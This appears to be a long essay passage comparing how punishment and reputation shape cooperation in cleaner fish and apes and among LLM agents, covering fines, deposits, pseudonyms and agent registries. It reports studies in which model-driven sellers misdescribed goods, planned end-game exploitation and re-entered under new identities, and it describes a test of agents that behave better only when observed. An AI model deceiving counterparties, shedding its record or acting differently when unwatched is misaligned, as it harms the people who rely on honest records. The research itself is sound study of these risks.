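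Models also differ in ways that no single trait explains. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, contributed only 5.4 tokens out of 20. Yet Kumar and colleagues found that reasoning versions of open-weight models played no more selfishly on average than other versions. Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of model. One rephrasing of Huynh's prompt lowered Grok 4.20's average contribution from 35.1 units to 20.6 without changing the rules. With so much variation, a study cannot measure the effect of punishment unless it also runs its own game without punishment.

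### From a penalty to better behaviour

A penalty can deter an agent only if the agent detects the loss, connects the loss to its own action, remembers it until the next chance to repeat that action, and has a reason to avoid another loss.

A fish that is chased will almost certainly notice, but a language-model agent can learn that it was punished only from its prompt. The prompts printed in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* list past contributions and the agent's own earnings, but not the punishment it received. In one example, the agent contributed 12 tokens, the others contributed 10, 14 and 8, and the agent earned 25.6. Two punishment points would have cut this to 19.6. If the prompt showed earnings after punishment, the agent would have had to recalculate them to notice the fine. If it showed earnings before punishment, the agent could not have noticed. Agents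 in Muralidharan's experiment may also have missed the ratings, because the prompt for choosing a contribution had no separate line for them. Part of the failure in these games may therefore come from how the researchers reported the penalty, which would be easy to fix.

An agent that notices a loss may still draw the wrong lesson from it. If agents punish high contributors, for example, an agent that learned perfectly from experience would contribute less. This can't fully explain the Qwen 2.5 results, because contributions also fell with the 3-billion-parameter model, where agents punished high and low contributors about equally. But AI agents have an advantage over animals, because a penalty can come with a written reason. A cleaner fish has to infer from the timing of a chase what it is being punished for, while an agent can read that it owes $50 for a message it sent last month.

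The third step depends on what stays in the agent's record. Agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning* saw only the previous five rounds of their own history, so an agent punished in round 3 could no longer see that punishment in round 9. A deployed agent without lasting memory needs a note from its operator to know it was punished. If the operator runs 1,000 copies and only one receives the note, the other 999 will act as before. Changing all of them permanently would require retraining or replacing the model.

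Written notes can change how an agent behaves even when its weights are fixed, though not always for the better. In another part of *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, a stronger model summarised the lessons of several short games and added them to the agents' prompts for a longer one. Many agents concluded that the others were bound to betray them. The agents averaged 154 tokens, compared with 251 for agents that played the same sequence of games but received only bland advice. An agent that remembers "I was fined after contributing 5 tokens" may decide to contribute more, or to distrust the group.

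Even an agent that understands and remembers a penalty may not act on it. Huynh and colleagues asked their agents, in separate calls, whether contributing or keeping everything had the higher expected payoff. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk of a catastrophe rose, but kept contributing nearly the same amount. A strong dislike of risk could explain this when there was some risk, but two of these models also contributed when there was none. The catastrophe struck the whole group and was not a punishment for anyone's conduct, but an agent that ignores whether a loss has a 10% or a 90% chance would probably also ignore how often an enforcer catches offenders.

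A stated goal can supply some of the missing motive, as the instruction to maximise profit did in the simulated market. That market's published rules also let an agent connect a fine to an offence.

One weak step can make punishment largely ineffective. Suppose an agent notices a fine 90% of the time, connects it to the right act in 80% of those cases, still has it on record in 70% of those, and acts on it in 20% of those. The chance of reform is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.2, or about 10%. Doubling the fine would help only if it made the agent more likely to act on it. A clearer notice could raise the first two figures, and a longer record could raise the third, but together they could not raise the chance of reform above 20%.

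### When the principal pays

A fine on an AI agent usually falls on its principal, since the agent has no money. A company acting as principal can notice a bill, keep it on file and care about the cost, so it may manage several of the steps better than the agent does. But it still needs a log showing which action caused the fine, and must then change the agent's instructions, restrict its tools or switch to another model. If the agent breaks a rule 200 times a day and the bill comes monthly, the agent will have broken it about 6,000 times before the company finds out.

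A faithful agent could shorten this process by taking the fine into account before it acts. If its instructions list the penalties, it can avoid a loss to its principal without ever having been fined. But if it is told only to maximise its principal's profit, the same faithfulness would lead it to break the rule when the expected fine is smaller than the gain. An added instruction to obey the rule whatever the cost could prevent this.

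The best target for a sanction depends on who can prevent a repeat of the offence and who gained from it. If the principal ordered the offence, ignored warnings about it or kept the proceeds, the principal should pay the fine. Fining the developer instead would leave the principal free to give the same order to another company's model.

Some faults come from the model itself, and the principal may be able to do little about them. Suppose 10,000 customers use a model that sometimes misstates prices, and each pays $5 a year in fines as a result. No customer would investigate over $5, but a single fine of $50,000 might persuade the developer to fix the model. The developer should pay in such a case, provided customers used the model as intended. If the developer had to pay for every misuse, including misuse it could neither see nor prevent, it would have reason to refuse harmless customers as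 well.

Sanctions on the agent, such as suspending it or limiting its tools, make most sense when harm is continuing or nobody can yet identify the principal. They are a poor substitute for fining a principal that can start another agent. In many cases an enforcer could suspend the agent first, then fine the principal, and let the principal recover the money from the developer if the model was at fault. These arguments rest on reasoning about incentives, since none of the experiments in this section varied who paid.

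### What games with tokens leave out

Behaviour in token games gives some indication of how agents behave in real work. Kumar and colleagues also had teams of agents analyse data and write scientific reports on a shared budget. Models that put more effort into a coordination game produced more accurate reports, even after the researchers controlled for general ability. However, the members of each team shared a goal, so the result is better evidence of how well agents work together than of how rivals with different principals respond to a fine.

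Tokens in a laboratory game are worth nothing to the agent, whereas a deployed agent may have instructions to save its principal real money, so it may respond more strongly to a fine. But violations are harder to establish outside the laboratory. In a public goods game everyone sees exactly what each player contributed, but a buyer may never discover that a seller's agent hid a defect, and the two sides may disagree about whether a rule required disclosure.

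The evidence is also limited by the models tested. The clearest comparison of play with and without punishment used Qwen 2.5, an old and fairly small model family by late 2026, and Huynh's newer models had no opportunity to punish. A better test would give current agents a stated duty to a principal who pays their fines, and tell only some of them the amount of each fine and the reason for it. If only the informed agents improved, that would suggest the earlier failures came more from missing information than from indifference to punishment.

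## Reputation and choice of partner in fish and apes

Punishment begins after an animal has been harmed, but a client fish that watches a cleaner at work can avoid being bitten by going elsewhere. The cleaner then loses a meal, and the client doesn't have to chase the cleaner. This kind of reputation doesn't require language, because the client sees the cleaner's behaviour for itself. Biologists call it image scoring when an animal decides whether to deal with another by watching how that animal treats its partner, and an audience effect when an animal changes its behaviour because others are watching.

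Among people, image scoring usually means helping someone who has helped others. The helper gives something up, so theorists have to explain why anyone would do it. They also have to account for people who refuse to help a cheat, because in the simplest models refusing damages the refuser's own reputation. Neither problem arises with client fish. A client gets better service at once by picking a good cleaner, and since most clients cannot cheat a cleaner, they have no reputation of their own to protect.

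### Choosing a cleaner by watching it

*Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism* (Bshary and Grutter, 2006) tested whether clients choose this way. The researchers put a bridled monocle bream, a common client on the Great Barrier Reef, in the middle of an aquarium with a cleaner at each end. Each cleaner had a model of a client. One model had prawn smeared on the side facing the bream, so its cleaner fed from it for about 250 seconds of the ten-minute trial and seemed to be giving good service. The other cleaner touched its bare model for only about 20 seconds. The researchers ran 14 trials in each of two successive years, and in both years the breams spent significantly more than half of their time near the feeding cleaner.

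The smell of food cannot explain this, because the researchers dropped the same amount of prawn into the other compartment. But the breams never saw a cleaner cheat, because a model cannot flinch. They may simply have preferred a working cleaner to one that was not working.

Pinto (2015), in *Adjustments of levels of cooperation in cleaner wrasse Labroides dimidiatus*, describes a test with live surgeonfish in place of the models. On one side the surgeonfish had parasites, and on the other the experimenters had removed them with a freshwater bath and a paintbrush, so the cleaner had little to do. This time, the longer a cleaner worked on a client with parasites, the less time the watching bream spent near it (a correlation of −0.88). Longer visits included more jolts, and the breams avoided cleaners that caused many jolts (−0.74). They did not clearly respond to jolts per 100 seconds (−0.17),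 although that would be the fairer measure, since a cleaner that causes two jolts in ten seconds cheats far more than one that causes two in three minutes. Pinto notes that an arriving client usually sees only the end of a visit, which is too little to judge a rate.

The test leaves some doubt about why the breams avoided some cleaners. Jolts and cleaning time were strongly correlated (0.92), so the breams may have been avoiding busy cleaners. Observations on a reef in Egypt help to settle this, because the cleaners there had just finished with a client. Arriving clients were most likely to stop and invite inspection if the previous visit had ended peacefully within the last five seconds, and least likely if it had just ended with the client darting off or chasing the cleaner. After more than five seconds, the way the visit had ended made no difference. Those clients had probably arrived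 too late to see it, and they could not learn about it from other fish.

### Better service in front of an audience

In the second half of the 2006 study, Bshary and Grutter tested whether cleaners respond to this. They gave each of 24 cleaners two plates at a time, and each plate held two items of fish flakes and two of prawn, which cleaners prefer. For half of the fish, the experimenters removed only the plate from which the cleaner ate prawn. For the other half, they removed both plates, as if a second client had seen the bite and left.

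A cleaner in this second group that ate both flake items and then a prawn item from the first plate got three items in total. If it left the prawn after eating the flakes, it could also eat two flake items and a prawn item from the second plate, for a total of five. These cleaners ate a larger share of flakes from the first plate than those in the other group (p = 0.002), but they still often ate the prawn. The typical cleaner ate only flakes from the first plate in 7 of 20 rounds, compared with 1.5 in the other group.

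Pinto objects that any species might learn such a task, since it only requires finding the order of eating that yields the most food. The thesis therefore also reports a test with live fish. Fifteen cleaners each served a surgeonfish for ten minutes with a bream in view in the next tank, and for ten minutes without one. The cleaners spent about as long on their clients in both conditions, but the clients jolted less often when the bream was there (p = 0.006). A smaller share of the cleaners' mouth contacts caused a jolt, so the cleaners were choosing their bites differently, not just taking fewer. They improved immediately, without laboratory training, although they may have learned to do this on the reef.

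### Which bystanders are worth impressing

A cleaner forgoes some mucus when it gives good service, so its service should depend on how much the bystander has to offer. Pinto tested this with 21 cleaners and plates of two sizes. A cleaner could take one bite of flakes or prawn from a small plate and up to three bites from a large one, but eating prawn ended the meal. While it fed from one plate, the other was sometimes visible behind a transparent partition, and the cleaner could reach that plate only if it ate nothing but flakes from the first.

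| Plate in use | Plate waiting | Most items if the cleaner eats prawn from the first plate | Most items if it eats only flakes there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Large | 1 | 4 |
| Large | Small | 3 | 4 |

On the first day, the presence and size of a waiting plate made little difference to the cleaners' choices. By the last session, they ate more flakes from the small plate when a large plate was waiting than when the small plate was alone. They also held back more when the waiting plate was large than when it was small.

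The results with live fish were less clear. Pinto tested six combinations of client and bystander, drawn from four species. Overall, clients jolted less often when a bystander was present (p = 0.006), but only one combination showed a clear effect on its own, a surgeonfish client with a bream watching. These data come from the audience experiment already described, so they do not independently confirm it.

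When the roles were reversed and a surgeonfish watched a bream being cleaned, service did not clearly improve, although the surgeonfish were slightly larger and so offered at least as much food. Surgeonfish are residents, while breams are visitors that can go to another cleaning station. Pinto infers that a bystander's freedom to go elsewhere may matter more than the amount of food it offers. The other two species made poor tests. The damselfish became territorial in captivity and attacked the cleaners. The thicklip wrasses jolted so rarely as clients that their service could hardly improve, and as bystanders they swam about constantly, so the cleaners may not have noticed an audience.

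### Good service as bait

Bystanders judge a cleaner by the visits they happen to see, and a cleaner can take advantage of this. During fieldwork in Egypt in 1999, an observer watched 47 cleaners and found five that bit unusually often. Large clients with a choice of cleaning stations jolted 13 to 21 times per 100 seconds with these five, compared with two or three times with ordinary cleaners. But the five were very attentive to small resident fish, and in about half of these visits the cleaner only rubbed the client's back with its fins, with its mouth pointing away so that it could not feed. A small fish carries few parasites and little mucus, so the cleaner gave up little food, and larger fish that saw the rubbing might come closer.

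The order of events fits this explanation. After a visit of pure rubbing, 70% of the following interactions ended with a jolt, compared with 55% expected by chance. Cleaners also rub clients to make peace after biting them. If these five had been making peace with the nearest small fish, rubbing should have followed bites more often than expected, but it did not. The trick worked only partly, because arriving clients still avoided the cleaners that bit more often than they avoided ordinary ones.

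Five fish are a small sample, and an observer cannot know why a large client approached. The cleaners also need not have understood what other fish believed, because with so many encounters a day they could have learned from experience that rubbing a small client often leads to a large meal.

Binning, Rey and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse* that normally cooperative cleaners can temporarily become biters. Mostly females do this, especially in the spawning season, when they need more energy. The researchers imitated that need by injecting some cleaners with cortisol, a stress hormone, and injected others with salt water for comparison. The fish came from two reefs at Lizard Island, one of which had three times as many client fish per square metre as the other and more than three times as many cleaners.

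Cortisol led cleaners to rub small clients more often only on the crowded reef. There, the treated cleaners also made large clients jolt more than small ones. On the sparse reef, treated cleaners cheated more, especially with small clients. Cortisol alone therefore does not produce this tactic. Binning and colleagues propose that cleaners on crowded reefs learn to manage their reputation, and then use that skill differently when they need more food.

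The evidence for deliberate luring is weak, however. On the crowded reef, small clients received fewer bites from treated cleaners than from untreated ones, but large clients did not jolt significantly more with treated cleaners. The treated cleaners may only have been trying to attract more clients. The result for rubbing was borderline (p = 0.049), and two reefs can differ in many ways besides the number of fish.

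### What happened when cleaners became scarce

Cyclones struck Lizard Island in 2014 and 2015, and in 2016 unusually warm water bleached its corals. Researchers who compared the reefs before and after found that the density of cleaners had fallen by 80%. The density of large clients had fallen less, from 78 to 34 per 150 square metres. *Access to Cleaning Services Alters Fish Physiology Under Parasite Infection* reports that, after the bleaching, no cleaners remained on four of the nine small reefs at the island where researchers had left them in place.

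Clients that could visit several stations now more often found the cleaner busy with another fish. Even so, a smaller share of them swam off when the cleaner made them wait. The next station was farther away, and its cleaner was probably busy too.

The cleaners' behaviour also changed. Researchers gave cleaners caught after the disturbances a plate test much like the one from 2006, and the presence of a second plate affected how they fed from the first much less than it had before (p = 0.028). The second plate still disappeared if they ate prawn, so these cleaners were missing out on food they could have eaten. They may have been following a habit that made sense on a reef where bystanders stay whatever they see. If so, audience effects could return within a fish's lifetime once cleaners become common again.

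Cleaners from a sparsely populated reef at the same island had also ignored audiences in 2009, years before the bleaching. This suggests that density is a better explanation than possible heat damage to the cleaners' ability to learn. The comparison also lacked an undisturbed reef, and the later fish had only five rounds of the test, whereas earlier ones had 20 or 30. The researchers recorded how many cleaning visits took place, how long they lasted and how often clients left without being served, but not how often cleaners bit clients. Service may not have become worse, since a cleaner with plenty of clients may be well fed and have less use for mucus.

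### What apes learn by watching

Chimpanzees choose partners based on their own experience. *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations* cites an experiment in which chimpanzees choosing a partner for a joint task preferred individuals that had worked well with them before. Reputation also requires learning from what happens to others.

Results for great apes are mixed. *Dogs (Canis familiaris) Evaluate Humans on the Basis of Direct Experiences Only* describes an experiment in which apes watched one person give grapes to a human beggar and another refuse. Chimpanzees then preferred the generous person, but the other great apes, including bonobos, did not. In *Do Chimpanzees Learn Reputation by Observation?*, Subiaul, Vonk and colleagues (2008) showed seven chimpanzees a similar scene and at first found no preference for the generous donor.

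After more chances to watch, however, the chimpanzees begged from generous donors they had not met before, and did so at the first opportunity. This is the strongest evidence, because they could not have learned about these people by begging from them. In a final experiment, the donors gave food to other chimpanzees or refused it, and three of the four observers preferred a new generous donor on the first trial. Subiaul and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees can judge strangers by eavesdropping, but this last result is weak support. If all four had chosen between two people at random, three or more would have picked the generous one 31% of the time.

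The chimpanzees might also have succeeded without judging anyone's conduct. Food gets eaten near a generous person, and a chimpanzee may approach a person or place it associates with food. Experimenters can rule out an association with the place by having the two people swap positions. An association with the person is harder to rule out, and the most convincing test would use a helpful or harmful act that involved no food.

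Abdai and Miklósi (2016), in *The Origin of Social Evaluation, Social Eavesdropping, Reputation Formation, Image Scoring*, also point out that an animal that prefers a generous person to a selfish one may be attracted to the first or avoiding the second, and that only a comparison with a neutral person can show which. Given a choice between a neutral person and one who had refused to help, for example, capuchin monkeys avoided the one who had refused. Abdai and Miklósi expect avoidance to be more widespread among animals, because dealing with a harmful partner is usually worse for an animal than missing a good one.

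The client fish in Egypt provide unusually complete evidence by this standard. Clients that had just seen a peaceful visit were more likely to invite inspection than clients that had probably seen nothing, and those that had just seen a conflict were less likely to. A client needs to react only to what is in front of it, while the chimpanzees had to remember two people and decide later which one to approach, so these results do not show that fish are better judges of character than apes.

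Negative results with apes also need caution, because an ape that fails one test may pass another. Even with children, similar tests give conflicting results. In one experiment reviewed by Abdai and Miklósi, six-month-old infants preferred a shape that had helped another up a hill to one that had pushed it down. In another, with adult actors and a ball, children of 17 and 22 months were equally ready to help a cooperative adult and an uncooperative one, and only those of 26 months favoured the cooperative one.

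### Whether apes behave better when watched

There is less evidence that apes try to improve their own reputation. In *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations*, children shared more and stole less when another child was watching, whereas chimpanzees behaved the same whether or not a groupmate could see them. Other researchers showed chimpanzees pictures of a chimpanzee's face, since pictures of eyes can make people more cooperative. Some individuals took valuable food a little more slowly, but not consistently. This second test is weaker because the chimpanzees looked at the faces no more than at the control images, so they may not have felt watched.

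Chimpanzees do respond to an audience when it can help them. Pinto cites a study of wild chimpanzees in which victims of an attack seemed to exaggerate their screams if a bystander ranked at least as high as the attacker, and so might step in. But a groupmate that sees a theft in an experiment may have nothing to offer or withhold, so the thief would have little reason to restrain itself.

Familiarity may also matter, because chimpanzees in a stable group have dealt with one another for years and learn little from one more act seen from a distance. A cleaner fish meets many clients that know much less about it. The experiments therefore show that chimpanzees did not manage their reputation where doing so would have gained them little. A fairer comparison with cleaner fish would let the observer choose between two possible partners immediately afterwards and give food to the one it chose.

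### Why freedom to leave matters

A simple calculation shows when a cleaner should hold back in front of a bystander. Let b be what it gains by biting its present client. Let g be the chance that the bystander comes over after seeing good service, and h the chance that it does so after seeing a bite. V is the value of serving the bystander, and W is what the cleaner would earn in the same time if the bystander left. Good service pays if

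(g − h)(V − W) > b

Suppose a bite is worth 2 to the cleaner, the bystander is worth 10, and the cleaner would gain 2 if the bystander left. On a crowded reef, the chance that the bystander stays might be g = 0.8 after it sees good service and h = 0.3 after it sees a bite. Good service then adds (0.8 − 0.3) × (10 − 2) = 4 on average, which is more than the bite is worth. If there is no other cleaner nearby, the bystander may stay even after seeing a bite. With h at 0.7, good service adds only (0.8 − 0.7) × (10 − 2) = 0.8, and the cleaner gains more by biting.

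Good service can also stop benefiting the cleaner even when bystanders are free to leave. If another client worth 8 is always waiting, W rises to 8 and good service brings in 0.5 × 2 = 1, again less than the bite. Both changes probably happened at Lizard Island, where clients had fewer cleaners to turn to and each cleaner had more clients. Service improves when clients gain options. Pinto cites observations that butterflyfish received better service once they could reach a few cleaning stations instead of just one.

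A bystander must also be able to see the offence, or g and h will be equal. A client's jolt is useful here because it is involuntary and easy to see. A cleaner can, however, control which clients it treats well in public, and biting cleaners seem to exploit this. Bystanders would be harder to fool if they gave less weight to good service to small clients, but no experiment has shown that they do.

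The bystander must be able to tell which individual it watched. On the reef this is easy, because the bystander goes straight to the cleaner it has been watching. If it came back an hour later and could not tell that cleaner from three others, each of the four would get only a quarter of the benefit of its own good service. In the crowded-reef example, that benefit would fall from 4 to 1, so a cleaner would do better by biting.

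Finally, cleaners and clients must keep needing each other. Clients pick up new parasites and cleaners have to eat every day, so there is usually another client worth attracting. A cleaner that expected no more clients would have no reason to avoid eating mucus, even if other fish were watching.

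## Reputation among AI agents: lasting identity, honest records and freedom to leave

When a client fish avoids a cleaner fish it has seen biting, it avoids the right one, because a cleaner cannot change its body. But an AI agent's operator can copy the agent, rename it, or put a different model behind the same name. Reputation restrains such an agent only if its record stays attached to whoever decides how it behaves. The record must also be honest, and others must be free to act on it.

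### What a name stands for

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists several ways an agent's name can mislead. One operator may run many valid identities at once, swap in an altered model while the agent is running, or deny responsibility for what the agent did.

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 orders without a mistake, and its operator then switches to a cheaper model that gets one order in 20 wrong. After another 100 orders, the record shows five mistakes in 1,100, a success rate of 99.5%, although the new model's rate is only 95%. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) therefore proposes that an identity should link the operator, the model or software version, the authority to make payments, the permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. Buyers would probably want to see both the operator's long record and the current version's short one. If every update erased the record, operators would have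 a reason not to improve their agents.

Copies raise the opposite problem, because the same agent can appear under many names. If a company runs 1,000 copies under separate names, a buyer cheated by one has no warning about the other 999, which would probably behave the same way. If the copies share a name, cheating by one loses business for all of them, so the company has more to lose. Copies that work for other principals need separate records because they do not share the company's interests.

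### When cheating pays

The economics of changing names is older than AI agents. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens when people online can drop a bad reputation by registering again. Their argument implies that cheating pays if

G > min(V, P + N)

G is the gain from cheating and V is the value of the good name, meaning the future profit that the cheat loses by carrying on under a damaged one. P is the price of a new identity and N is the disadvantage of being a newcomer. A cheat picks whichever loss is smaller. For an agent whose good name is worth $1,000, the results might be these:

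| Price of a new identity | Newcomer's disadvantage | Cheating pays if it gains more than |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $50 | $51 |
| $1 | $300 | $301 |
| $500 | $300 | $800 |
| $2,000 | $300 | $1,000 |

In the first row, a name worth $1,000 restrains the agent no more than one worth $51 would. In the last row, a new identity costs so much that the agent would keep its damaged name, so raising the price further would have no effect.

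Friedman and Resnick modelled a large population whose members meet at random. Two players who cooperate get 1 each, and two who defect get nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can look up the record of any name. If names are permanent, everyone can keep cooperating, because others will defect against a player who has just cheated.

If players can change names freely, established players can still protect cooperation by treating newcomers badly. The newcomer cooperates while the established player often defects, and the prospect of going through this again discourages anyone from starting over under a new name. If a tenth of the players leave and are replaced each round, this treatment loses about 5% of what full cooperation would yield. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable set of strategies does noticeably better in a large population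 where players sometimes make mistakes. Easy name changes therefore reduce the benefits of cooperation even if nobody cheats, and honest newcomers bear most of the loss.

### Deposits and entry fees

A good name can also increase the temptation to cheat, because customers trust a well-known agent with more money. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model this and ask how much a deposit would help. In each period an agent handles business worth v. It earns a fee of f per dollar if it is honest and can steal a share θ if it is not. It must deposit a share s of v, which it forfeits if it cheats, and tying up each dollar costs it a. If a new identity is free and the cost of doing good work is small enough to ignore, cheating brings no immediate advantage once

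s ≥ (θ − f)/(1 − a)

Suppose an agent handles $1,000, could steal half of it, earns a 5% fee and loses 2% on any money it ties up. To remove the gain from cheating, the deposit must be about $459. A cheat would then keep $500 − $459 = $41, and an honest agent would keep its $50 fee minus $9 for the deposit, also $41. The deposit costs the honest agent almost a fifth of its fee. An agent with a valuable reputation needs a smaller deposit because it already has something to lose, so this remedy also burdens newcomers most.

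*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested deposits in a simulated market where GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. Sellers who described their items honestly made $4 on a good item and $1 on a poor one, but they made $6 by selling a poor item as a good one. Buyers discovered the quality after paying and then rated the seller. In a second version, sellers could back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit, and a buyer could pay $1 to challenge a false claim and collect the deposit.

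With ratings alone, sellers misdescribed an average of 45.8 of 357 sales. With deposits, the average was 14 of about 462, and both buyers and sellers were better off. A seller who backs a false claim with a deposit earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, where p is the chance that the buyer challenges it. This is more than the $4 from an honest sale only if buyers challenge fewer than a quarter of such claims.

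The researchers also asked sellers about their plans in the market without deposits. Every seller planned to exploit the end of the game, when a good reputation would no longer have value, and about 63% showed an intention to abandon a damaged identity and return under a new one. The questions may have suggested some of these ideas, but Lei and colleagues report that sellers did re-enter the market strategically. A deposit deters a seller even in its last round, when it no longer has a reason to protect its reputation.

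The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were only five runs per version and misdescribed sales varied widely between runs. In further tests, where sellers could talk to one another and came under financial pressure, misdescribed sales averaged fewer than ten even without deposits. In a simulated price war, deposits reduced them only from 9.8 to 8.0.

Entry fees are simpler than deposits because nobody has to judge whether an agent cheated. But Friedman and Resnick show that a fee high enough to deter rich players may exclude poor ones. A $1,000 fee would mean little to a large company but could keep out a student with one useful agent.

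### Credentials and privacy

Another remedy is to tie each agent to a verified person or company, its principal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a reputation system could then disregard endorsements when many come from agents of the same principal. A principal that cheats also cannot escape its record by renaming its agent, and a victim knows whom to sue.

Making every agent's principal visible would reduce privacy. A competitor could watch a company's agents to learn which suppliers it is considering. People seeking advice about an illness through an agent may not want their names attached to the request.

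Friedman and Resnick propose a way to limit this cost, which they call a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. It works like a letter in a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper:

1. The applicant writes a new identifier on the letter, seals the envelope and signs the outside with its real name.
2. An intermediary checks the signature and confirms that this applicant has not had an identifier for this market before.
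3. The intermediary signs the envelope without opening it, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter.
4. The applicant takes out the letter and shows it to others in the market, who can see that the identifier is genuine but not whose it is.

Encryption can replace the envelope. The applicant stays anonymous but gets only one identifier, so newcomers no longer have to accept worse treatment because other people change their names. For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to principals, because one principal can create any number of agents. The limit would also be only as strong as the check in the second step. For example, a company that can register a subsidiary for $100 can get a new identity for about $100.

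### What agent registries contained in 2026

The most prominent open registry for AI agents uses ERC-8004, a standard that launched in January 2026 on Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together). The standard describes separate registries for identities, client feedback and independent checks of an agent's work. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. The registry for independent checks was not yet running on any of them.

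| Blockchain | Registered agents | Agents with a valid file that lists a service | Reviewers flagged as fake or coordinated | Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 3% | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 4% | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 50,985 | 15% | 90.6% | 86.8% |

Most registrations were placeholders. Ratings used incompatible scales, and few pointed to a transaction that anyone could verify. Faking or ruining a reputation typically cost between a quarter of a cent and six cents. Cheap false praise also reduces the newcomer's disadvantage in the pseudonym calculation. If a few cents' worth of ratings could make a new agent look established, the threshold in the table's first row would fall from $51 to little more than $1.

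Owners can also transfer an identity to someone else. Since ratings belong to the identity, the new owner can inherit a good record it didn't earn.

The standard's designers expected buyers to rely on other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust, rather than on a simple average of all ratings. Xiong and colleagues found that no such services existed yet.

Payments may provide a more honest record than ratings, because a payment costs money. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) collected 66 million payments made between March and August 2026 through x402, a system that lets software pay for online services automatically. They totalled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent. Remedies that work for larger purchases are too expensive for payments this small. For example, an independent evaluator with a minimum fee of $1 would cost a hundred times as much as the median purchase.

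Anduin rates providers separately for each buyer. It finds other customers of the providers the buyer already uses, then checks where else those customers spend money. Each customer's influence depends on how much they have paid the providers they share with the buyer, so an impostor would have to spend real money at businesses it does not control. In a test on 813 buyers, the best version's top-ranked provider was the buyer's next choice 23.6% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by number of customers. Manipulating Anduin cost about 20% of what the targeted buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% for a standard recommendation method.

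These results show that the system predicts what buyers will choose, but not that it predicts whether they will be satisfied. The protection is also modest in dollars. The average x402 buyer spent about $37 over the whole period, and 20% of that is roughly $7.50. A new provider with no customers in common with the buyer gets no rating at all, so this system also puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

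### Do agents respond to a reputation?

An honest record has no effect unless other agents act on it. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran an early test of this using the donor game. They gave 12 copies of a model 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds, a donor chose how much to give to a recipient, who received double that amount. No pair met twice, so a donor could expect a return only from others who learned of its generosity. Donors saw what the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, what its partner in that turn had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds.

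After each game the richer half of the agents survived, and six new agents received the survivors' strategies as advice. Over ten such generations, donations grew among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents but not reliably among Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o agents. Even among Claude agents, they grew in only three of five runs. In those three runs the first generation gave 50% to 54% of its resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two, so a small difference at the start may have decided the outcome.

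In another version, donors could also spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude agents ended up richer on average, although they punished in only 0.06% of encounters. Either the threat of punishment was enough or the improvement was partly due to chance, since results varied widely between runs. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and became much poorer.

*CoopEval* compares reputation with other ways of supporting cooperation. Six models played four games, with instructions to maximise their own points. The table shows how much of the gain from full cooperation they achieved on average:

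| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| One game with no support | 7% |
| New partners, with their records and those of their past partners | 23% |
| New partners, with only their own records | 32% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that can play on the agents' behalf | 70% |
| Binding contracts | 80% |

Reputation worked less well in *CoopEval* when the models had more information, whereas Claude's agents in the donor game had done better with the longer chain of records. In theory the longer chain should help, because it distinguishes an agent that refused to help a cheat from one that refused to help a cooperator. The models in *CoopEval* may not have used the extra history well. They defected in 80% to 100% of cases against partners that had just defected, but they also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than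 with partners that had no history.

Gossip worked much better. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the donor game in which the recipient posts a public message about the donor after each round. Without messages, six of eight models never cooperated, and the other two cooperated 36% and 8% of the time. With messages, all eight cooperated at least 60% of the time, and five at least 94%. When agents knew which round would be the last, the models trained to reason at length mostly refused to cooperate even with gossip. Like a cleaner fish with no more clients to attract, they had no future gains to protect by cooperating.

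The wording of the messages seems to matter. When the researchers replaced them with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents were told what the numbers meant, and several models did worse even then. This might help explain why gossip worked better than the plain records in *CoopEval*, but the two studies also used different games and models, and Zhu's agents had more reason to care about the future.

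Zhu and colleagues also added two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised the rest. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than these two, partly because the honest agents checked gossip against their own experience. A buyer new to a market has no experience to check gossip against. The experiment also had only two liars, whereas in some registries most reviewers look fake or coordinated.

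A record may also mislead if an agent behaves well only when it believes others will find out. *SODE* (2026) includes a test for this, in which a model faces the same choice after being told either that its decision will go on a public record or that it will stay anonymous. If its decisions differ, the record is a poor guide to what the agent does unobserved. This matters most to buyers of services whose quality is hard to check.

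The agents in the donor games and *CoopEval* could not change their names, so these experiments test whether agents use reputations when identities are fixed. Of the experiments discussed here, only Lei's market let agents start again under a new identity.

### Who is free to leave

Cleaner fish treat clients better when the clients can go elsewhere, and the same should hold for an agent that sells a service. If a buyer would have to spend $500 to connect its systems to another provider, it would put up with as much as $500 in overcharging from its current one, however bad that provider's reputation was.

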